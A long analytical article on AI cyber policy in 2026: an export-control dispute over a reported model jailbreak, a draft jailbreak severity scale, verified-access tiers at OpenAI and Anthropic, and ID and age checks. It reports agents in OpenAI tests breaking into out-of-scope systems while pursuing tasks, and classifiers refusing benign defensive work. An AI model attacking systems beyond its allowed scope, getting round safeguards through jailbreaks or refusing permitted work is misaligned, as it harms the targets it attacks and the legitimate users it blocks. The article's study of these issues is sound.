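Officials thought that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the fullest version of their case, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that was true, the safety margin had failed completely, and anyone who learned the method had something close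 to Mythos 5.

The two sides also disagreed about the phone calls that preceded the order. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Accounts also differed on whether the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been at a wellness retreat.

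There is a reasonable argument for suspending a model before the facts are clear, because a government can lift a suspension later but can't undo a hostile state's discovery of a vulnerability with the model. If officials believed what Fox Business reports, a pause of a few days would have been easy to justify. Nineteen days is harder to justify, because defenders also went without the model during that time while attackers could use other models.

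Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a commercial product, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. It is right that other developers' models would also fail this standard. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. CNAS reports that the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April within six hours of testing. The US government did not restrict that model. Officials could answer that the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was more dangerous, but the case for withdrawal would then depend on what the jailbreak gave access to, not on its existence alone.

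Senator Mark Warner accepted that export limits on advanced models might sometimes be justified. He told CyberScoop that such limits needed a transparent process with consistent standards, and questioned whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had influenced this limit.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic defended itself mainly by rerunning the tasks in the Amazon report on less capable models. It found that several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

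This comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique can do. If small models can find the flaws in a test, the test is too easy to show how much more the jailbroken model could have done. Finding out would require applying the technique to software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and seeing whether Fable 5 finds them too. Anthropic's post does not report such a test, and the comparison does not cover whatever the other five companies had found.

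Anthropic's account also became more detailed. On 12 June, the company described a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities. Its 30 June account added the exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. In her view, the researchers had made the kind of defensive requests security staff make every day, and had needed several manual steps to get their results. She argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix this behaviour, because a model that refused such requests would be worse at repairing software. She called the order hasty and misguided.

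Moussouris's reading supports Anthropic on the facts. She knows the subject and export controls well, having helped renegotiate international rules on intrusion software. However, Anthropic chose her, and she was judging only one paper. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but by her account her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so their letter is better evidence of how useful they found the model than of how serious the jailbreak was.

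The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, carried out the closest thing to an official test. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, part of the department thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the department to ban the model. Both views can be right, because strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the assessment comes secondhand from Anthropic, without any figures. Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with verifying how often the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes.

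### The new classifier and the people it blocks

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say by how much.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block variations of it. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just said could find the same vulnerabilities. It had also said that publicly available models needed no bypass to do so. If that is right, someone who tries Amazon's technique today may well find the same flaws with the weaker model. The new classifier adds real protection only if the technique could have unlocked stronger capabilities, which Anthropic denied.

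Moussouris was wrong that Anthropic could not block the behaviour, but her prediction that any fix would weaken the model for defence seems to have been right. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive so that they avoid export controls themselves.

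Complaints had begun well before the new classifier. In April, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) described how the earlier Opus 4.7 refused a harmless question about configuration options in a programming tool. When Fable 5 came out, technology workers reported that it would not do basic defensive tasks, and the open letter said its protections were a source of humour on launch day. According to an article on longform.social, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine work on incident response and forensics to Opus 4.8. The Resilient Cyber article describes the same thing happening to a request for recent literature on jailbreaks.

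These are individual reports from people with a reason to be annoyed, and they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Lee's is still useful evidence, because Anthropic lists incident response as benign, a category the classifiers are not meant to block. By the company's own definition, those fallbacks were mistakes. They suggest that, at launch, the classifiers were reacting more to the subject of security than to signs of harm.

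Later figures show that Anthropic could narrow some of its safeguards quickly. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update on 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. At launch, Fable 5 had passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so there was a lot of room for improvement. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* is less precise about cybersecurity, reporting that Claude Opus 5 still sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user may trigger a fallback with a document someone else wrote.

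### A scale for jailbreaks

Along with the four categories, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software security flaws from 0 to 10.

The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
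- Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public one gets the full score.

The assessor adds up the scores to get one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level, for example because no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that disables safety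 behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and getting a model to reproduce a database attack from common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given the attacker a way into a huge number of systems. It would therefore score high for capability gain. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, its output would be the same, but the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0 because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

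This is a sensible way to decide whether one company should withdraw one model. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawal mostly inconveniences honest users. This method works less well for measuring total danger. Suppose five developers each release a model slightly better at hacking than the last, and someone jailbreaks each in turn. Every jailbreak scores low because the previous model was nearly as good, yet attackers end up with far more help than they had at the start.

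Resilient Cyber raises a different objection, drawn from two decades of CVSS. Organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, although the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a method that includes such factors. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because none of its four axes measures how much more dangerous the same jailbreak is in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

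### Would the scale have settled the dispute?

In Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could do everything the jailbroken model did. Capability gain would then be zero, so scoring would stop at CJS-0. In the account Fox Business reports, the jailbreak gave access to the more advanced model's full abilities. Capability gain and breadth would then both be high, putting the result near the top of the scale. Both sides could therefore apply the scale correctly and reach very different scores, because they disagree about what the jailbreak made possible.

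The scale would still have helped in June, because it shows that the government and Anthropic needed to establish what the technique could get out of Fable 5 that nobody could get elsewhere. Arguments about whether the jailbreak was "narrow", or whether Anthropic had been reckless, would have mattered less. An evaluator with the report, the model and a set of difficult test programs could probably have answered the main question within days. But the government's letter left out the details of the technique, which an evaluator would need to rate it on the scale.

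The other axes would also have caused some difficulty. Moussouris's point about the manual steps suggests a low score for ease of weaponisation. The discoverability score would have changed during the dispute, since press reports described the technique within days of the order. Moussouris also argued that Anthropic could not fix the behaviour. She meant this as a reason to leave the model alone, but it resembles one of the draft's grounds for raising a level.

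Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. Developers like to advertise how well their safeguards perform, which gives them an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, score them and coordinate repairs. In June, a CJS-0 rating from Anthropic would hardly have persuaded officials who already thought the company was dismissing their concerns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the channel Anthropic opened after the suspension for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other developers, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports.

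Even an agreed severity score would not have settled what the government should do. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately after it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, but no level on the scale corresponds to withdrawing a model. The scale also includes no guidance for governments on what to do while the severity is still unknown, as it was on 12 June.

CNAS addresses this part of the problem more directly by proposing a standing government process that would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several developers and match the response to the risk. Its four axes overlap with Anthropic's but add depth, which is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that an agent carries out by itself. It would have been useful to assess the depth of Amazon's technique, because much of the fear about Mythos-class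 models concerns agents that can conduct whole attacks. The responses CNAS lists range from fixing the jailbreak to cutting off public access, with intermediate steps that include limiting access to users with a verified identity. Anthropic could not take that step in June because it had no quick way to check who most of Fable 5's users were.

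## Verified access for security professionals at OpenAI and Anthropic

When the export order arrived in June, Anthropic knew too little about most of its users to treat them differently from one another. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer verified access for security work, which relaxes some safeguards for people who pass a check.

### Why a check can work where wording fails

In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 people who claimed to be carrying out an authorised test were lying, and nothing in the claim distinguished them from the honest testers. A check outside the conversation can help if liars are less likely than honest testers to pass it. Suppose it admits 90% of honest testers and 10% of liars. The company then relaxes its safeguards for 891 honest testers and one attacker, so the chance that a person with relaxed safeguards is lying is about 0.1%, compared with 1% without the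 check. The other 99 honest testers still face the ordinary safeguards.

The result depends on how much more often honest applicants pass the check than criminals do. Asking for a photo ID probably doesn't widen that gap much, since criminals have passports too. Proof of past security work is harder to fake, but some honest applicants don't have it.

### OpenAI's levels, from May to November

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had three levels in May 2026, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders had the same model with classifiers that blocked fewer requests, for work such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. A small group of critical infrastructure defenders had a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to accept more security requests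 rather than to be more capable. It was meant for penetration testing and red teaming, in which testers simulate an attack on an organisation that has agreed to it.

OpenAI illustrates the access levels with a published flaw in React, a tool for building web pages. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write code to exploit the flaw, but offered safer help such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on, but declined to use it against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live address and tested it on the practice server.

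By August many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That month OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Daybreak Blue offered general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offered specialist models for work closer to attacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits.

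| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here because, although OpenAI had removed the screening around the model for Blue members, the model's own training still led it to refuse. Red members got a model that was trained differently. OpenAI chose requests of the kind that models are most likely to refuse, so the 2.0% doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

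OpenAI has since narrowed what the Blue tier covers. According to OpenAI's help page at the end of November, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models. To get fewer refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, customers need Red. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although in August OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires an approval on top of Red. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model Critical, the top level of its scale for cyber risk. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) gives some idea why. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits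 for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's general models block most cyber work. On 6 October, the company replaced the programme's single level of access with three. The terms below come from its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December.

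| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
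| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Sign-in | Multi-factor; phishing-resistant from 15 December | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| Devices and staff | No listed requirement | Company-controlled devices, background checks | The same, plus malware protection on managed devices |

Every tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2. In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, who now move to Specialized Access. An independent researcher with a paid plan can therefore get Anthropic's strongest model, with fewer blocks on defensive work, by passing an identity check and describing that work. OpenAI, by contrast, has tightened access, at least for individuals who want fewer refusals from its newest models.

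The Defense tier also covers some work that arguably should not need a check. Incident response, which Anthropic classed as benign in July, is now among the tasks for which a security professional may need to show a passport. Anthropic says ordinary users can still review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts, but the inclusion of incident response in the tier suggests the company expects false positives on this work to continue for some time.

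### A small firm applies

Suppose a building society hires a six-person penetration-testing firm to try to break into its website. The firm wants Claude to write and run exploits, which requires Red Team Access. Its Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access, so to get Red Team Access, the firm has to open a Claude Enterprise or API account before it can apply for it.

An administrator submits the firm's legal name, address and registration number, along with their own details. A better-known firm could then prove its standing with a single item, such as an accreditation from the testing body CREST or a recent credit for a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The Leeds firm has neither, so Anthropic asks for all of the following:

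- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

The firm must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. These are the firm's own assurances, though Anthropic's software enforces some of the account settings. The instructions on API keys conflict. In the application, Anthropic asks the firm to replace its keys at least every seven days, but the setup steps for Red Team Access require the firm to turn them off.

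If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while Anthropic considers the rest of its request. Red Team Access may follow after two weeks. But approval covers only internal use, which for this firm means its own website and laptops, not the client work that makes up almost all of its business. To work for the building society, it must apply separately to offer a managed service, which takes about another week. Under that arrangement, the firm's own staff must operate Claude, and the client may receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Even if Anthropic meets every target, the firm waits about three weeks before it can use Claude for the building society.

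Some requests remain blocked after that. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier, although a building society might reasonably want to know whether its website can survive a flood of traffic. Anthropic also prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. In a September email to a customer, Anthropic (2026) ruled out ransomware development whatever the customer's status. Testing the systems that transfer money between banks would require Specialized Access. The building society will probably meet some false positives on permitted work, which it can report through a form that Anthropic described in the same email.

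The Leeds firm would find it harder to predict OpenAI's decision. OpenAI allows members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but it also bars Daybreak from "customer-facing workflows" and sends companies with such work to a separate partner programme. Its help page lists the subjects a reviewer may ask about, but doesn't specify which documents qualify or give a target time for a decision.

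### Identity, competence, control and permission

A company that relaxes its safeguards needs to know who the applicant is, whether they do security work, whether the person now using the account is the one it approved, and whether the target's owner has agreed to the specific test. The requirements cover some of these points much more thoroughly than others.

| What has to be true | Requirements that help | What remains possible |
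| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity: the applicant is who they claim to be | Photo ID and sometimes a selfie for individuals; registration details for organisations | A real person or company fronts for someone else |
| Competence: the applicant does security work | Certifications, published flaws, test reports, client references | A skilled tester is also a criminal |
| Control: the approved person is using the account | Phishing-resistant sign-in, short-lived keys, approved networks, company devices | An intruder takes over an open session, or the member cooperates |
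| Authorisation: the target's owner has agreed to this task | Promises in the application and the terms of use | The member attacks someone who never agreed |

Both companies have put a lot of effort into securing accounts. An attacker can lure someone to a lookalike page, collect their login code and enter it on the real site seconds later. Phishing-resistant methods such as hardware keys and passkeys prevent this by signing a message tied to the site's address, so whatever the lookalike page collects won't work elsewhere. OpenAI began requiring stronger sign-in on 1 June for individuals using its most permissive models, and since 1 September it has required hardware keys for every individual Daybreak account. Anthropic's deadline for Defense Access is 15 December.

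After 15 December, members with Defense Access can no longer use long-lived API keys, which work for anyone who copies them. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement the company recommends. The customer's program presents a signed token from an identity system the customer already runs. Anthropic checks the token against rules the customer has set, then returns a pass that expires within minutes.

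Short-lived passes would have been quite effective against the French-speaking activist who used stolen keys to attack political organisations for a month. Even keys that expired every seven days would have forced the activist to steal new ones about four more times. An intruder who controls the customer's server is harder to stop, because the server can keep requesting new passes.

Limiting the number of accounts in each organisation also helps. If every account had an independent 1% chance of being taken over in a year, an organisation with 75 accounts would have a 53% chance of losing at least one. With 25 accounts, the chance would be 22%.

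None of these methods fully protects a session that is already open. Browsers keep people signed in with small files called cookies, which malware can copy. OpenAI's August examples include a request for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. A red team may well need such a tool to show a client the danger, but a thief could use it to take over a verified member's session. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities it would still block, so either it changed its policy over the summer or it distinguishes between writing the tool and using it.

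Authorisation gets the least checking, although it is what makes a test legal. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Its evidence list for testing firms doesn't include this confirmation, even though these firms mostly attack other people's systems and the GTG-1002 hackers pretended to be such a firm. The tier's description does restrict firms to authorised work, but a promise made once in an application is weak evidence that a test six months later is authorised.

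OpenAI leaves this check to the customer. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, Trusted Access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope", and organisations should compare each sensitive action with the approved scope before it happens. In May, the company acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems a user was targeting and whether the work was authorised.

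GPT-6 Cyber's training addresses a related problem, which is models attacking systems outside their assigned scope. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a hard assignment and surrounds it with easily hacked services that are out of bounds. Riley reports that without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With the instructions, it never did. This is a large improvement in keeping to the scope a user states, but it doesn't protect against a user who lies about that scope. If the GTG-1002 operators had listed their 30 targets as authorised, a model that respected scope perfectly could still have attacked all 30.

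Neither company's help page lists a check with the target itself, such as the website code that might have exposed GTG-1002.

### Resold accounts and dishonest members

Stolen accounts are easier to deal with than sold ones, because the owner of a stolen account wants it back. A member who sells access will touch the hardware key whenever the buyer needs it. Both companies restrict use by outsiders, and OpenAI expressly forbids sharing or selling access. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved networks by default, so a buyer would have to route traffic through the seller's office. This makes resale more awkward and leaves evidence, but doesn't prevent it.

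Insiders are even harder to screen out, because they can pass every check honestly. Some of the attackers in Anthropic's September report seem to have done real security work. If attackers hold the same certificates and references as everyone else, both groups in the example pass at similar rates and the check stops helping. Requiring evidence of competence may even favour the more dangerous applicants, since skilled attackers can provide it more easily than clumsy ones.

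Both companies keep monitoring users after approving them. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data by default, and LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in return for models without their filters. OpenAI suspends access when suspicious activity crosses a threshold. If an organisation gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only that user, after warnings and human review. Otherwise everyone in the organisation can lose access. OpenAI's appeal instructions refer to a seven-day period. A mistaken suspension could take up most of the time the Leeds firm has for a test.

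Security professionals routinely write exploits for legitimate work, which is why these programmes exist and also why verified members are hard to monitor. An exploit alone is little evidence of misuse, so the company has to look for other signs, such as a hospital's security team suddenly examining a foreign ministry's systems. The company can spot this mismatch because it knows the member's employer and stated work, which it wouldn't know for an anonymous account.

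Knowing how often members abuse their access would settle much of this argument. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages describe how a member can lose access but don't give the number who have, so outsiders can't use them to estimate the share of members who abuse it.

### Who gets left out

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance, while the open-source projects they depend on have no such budgets. Volunteers maintain much of the software inside commercial products, and they have to deal with the reports when large companies' tools find flaws in it.

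This is a fair criticism of GPT-6 Cyber, which no individual can apply for. It is less fair to Anthropic's Defense Access, which names open-source maintainers among its intended users and gives them the Mythos models for the price of a paid plan. That tier covers confirming and repairing flaws, which is much of a maintainer's work. Independent researchers who write exploits have a stronger complaint, because neither company lets them apply for the tier meant for that work, however good their record.

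Cost is part of the problem. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in September for subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. Subsidies help a hospital that qualifies for access but can't pay, but they don't help a capable tester whose eight-month-old company must wait another four months to meet the minimum registration age.

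Anthropic can refuse foreign applicants for reasons that better evidence wouldn't change. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal that include the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities and the risk that a government compels access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, though it says it wants to include more organisations abroad.

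The concern about compulsion is reasonable because an honest security firm may have no lawful way to refuse an order from its own government, and hardware keys don't help if the government can demand those too. But the firm has done nothing wrong, its customers still need protection, and Anthropic's offer to let rejected applicants try again after seven days is little help to those rejected because of their country. A published list of excluded jurisdictions would at least save such firms the effort of applying, although attackers could also use it to decide where to register a front company.

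### Companies as gatekeepers

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations that had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The article argued that access to models had become a competitive advantage in an industry that used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. It also noted that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous for general sale.

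Anthropic's October tiers partly address this because firms can read the evidence list, which reduces their need to lobby and shows them what they lack if they fail. OpenAI states that no purchase or contract guarantees access, but its criteria include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could justify almost any decision. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

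The conflict of interest is more serious than the vague wording. OpenAI sells Daybreak as a suite of security products, and Shao describes the cybersecurity market as an important part of its plan to win business customers. OpenAI therefore decides whether other security vendors may use models that would help them compete with it. Even an honest reviewer may find a competitor's application less persuasive, which is reason enough to want an outside body to hear appeals. The June dispute over Fable 5 showed that government involvement isn't automatically the answer, but a company that decides which firms can defend themselves best should probably have to explain its decisions to someone other than the rejected applicant.

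### Attackers who never apply

An attacker can avoid all these checks by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights so that anyone can run it. The developer then has no account to verify or log to examine, and the user can retrain the model to refuse less. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates their lag behind the leading closed models. If that lag holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber would appear around May or June 2027.

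OpenAI accepts that the advantage is temporary. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI before such offensive abilities become widely available. This is a coherent argument for verified access, but it also makes delays more harmful. The Leeds firm's three weeks of applications would take up about a tenth of a window lasting six or seven months. An honest defender rejected by a programme loses the whole window, even though keeping an attacker out only delays the attacker by the same period.

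Attackers have also begun to succeed without the best models. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. At least some attackers still prefer closed models enough to pay for them, so account controls are worth having. But the NCSC found that the attacks were of familiar kinds, though faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

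Verified access can do little directly against those attacks, since they don't depend on the restricted models. It is more useful against the rarer attacker who needs a flaw nobody else has found, such as one of the 588 new ones in the Linux kernel. Keeping GPT-6 Cyber from that attacker until next summer helps only if, by then, developers have fixed the flaws and server operators have installed the fixes. Mozilla had already shipped fixes for many of the Firefox flaws when OpenAI announced the model.

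## Government ID and age checks for ordinary users

Ordinary users now face identity checks just to keep using a chatbot, while security professionals go through them to get something extra. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for government ID in April 2026. OpenAI has estimated ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour since January 2026, and it asks adults who want to correct a wrong guess for a selfie or ID. Nearly everyone who faces these checks is honest, so a small burden on each person adds up quickly.

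### What Anthropic collects

According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, a user needs a physical photo ID such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic rejects photocopies, scans and digital driving licences, and may also ask for a live selfie. In June Anthropic accepted webcam selfies, but by November the page mentioned only phones. By then the page had also expanded to cover checks on businesses.

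A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic sets the rules for how Persona uses them and for how long it keeps them. Anthropic doesn't copy or store the images itself or train models on them, but its staff can open the records through Persona's platform when they need to, for example to review an appeal.

Anthropic's new privacy policy for consumer accounts took effect on 8 July. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* briefly describes the change as a request to confirm age or identity. According to the details quoted in PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the data collected depends on the method and can include the identity document and its number, a photo or video of the user's face, and a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software can compare with another picture of the same person.

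PPC Land also quotes Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer, who objects that the policy presents the biometric check as a choice without explaining what happens to people who decline. Under European data protection law, consent counts only if refusing carries no penalty. Anthropic lists other legal grounds, including legitimate interests and legal obligation, but European law is stricter about biometric data than ordinary personal data. If refusing means losing the account, Chib's objection seems right.

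### Who has to show ID

Anthropic has given two accounts of when it asks users for ID. According to its help page, a request may appear when someone opens certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. In June, its spokesperson Michael Aciman described a much narrower policy. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, Aciman said the policy applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal.

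These descriptions conflict. A user can open a restricted feature without having done anything to attract a flag, and a user going through a routine check has nothing to appeal. The broader list appears in both versions of the page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison made by a user, so it was not a later addition. The help page is probably the better guide. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) adds that a check can follow access from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, or unauthorised resale of an account.

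Users whose photo is blurry can try again several times and then write to Anthropic. Those who pass the check but are still banned must send a separate appeal form to the company's Safeguards team. In June the page gave four possible reasons for such a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, violations of the terms of service, being under 18, and creating the account from an unsupported location. The November version gives only the first two, as examples, so banned users now have less idea what to contest.

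### Estimating age from behaviour

OpenAI estimates a user's age and asks for documents only if the user disputes the estimate. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals that include the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. Its current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. If the system estimates that a user may be under 18, or OpenAI lacks the information to be confident, the account gets the teenage version of ChatGPT. This version limits graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play, among other things, but the account otherwise keeps working.

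An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT can verify their age through Persona, usually with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults resented having to give more personal details to correct a mistake they hadn't made.

OpenAI doesn't give an error rate on either page, but a rough example shows why such complaints are likely. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the system catches 90 of them while misjudging 5% of the adults. It would put 45 adults in the teenage version, a third of everyone there. Asking all 1,000 users for ID would be far more intrusive, so prediction is the better option for most people. But it requires OpenAI to analyse everyone's habits, including what they talk about. Users who object can verify their age instead, which requires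 a different kind of personal data, and OpenAI then stops running the prediction on their account.

In January OpenAI promised that adults misjudged as minors would always have a fast, simple way to restore full access. But in November it warned that verification was not available to every account, and that a fault in the phone apps showed the option to people who couldn't use it. It still promised that adults could verify at any time if an updated prediction had moved them to restricted access.

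Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so mistaking an adult for a minor has more serious consequences. According to *Age assurance on Claude*, Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of a user under 18 and restores them if the user passes an age check by another contractor, Yoti.

| | Claude identity check | Claude age check | ChatGPT age check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor | Persona | Yoti | Persona |
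| User provides | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | A selfie, a photo ID or an "over 18" proof from Yoti's app | A live selfie, a photo ID or both |
| AI company gets | Access to the records when needed | Pass or fail | Date of birth or an age estimate |
| Contractor deletes images | No published date | As soon as it has checked the age | Within seven days |
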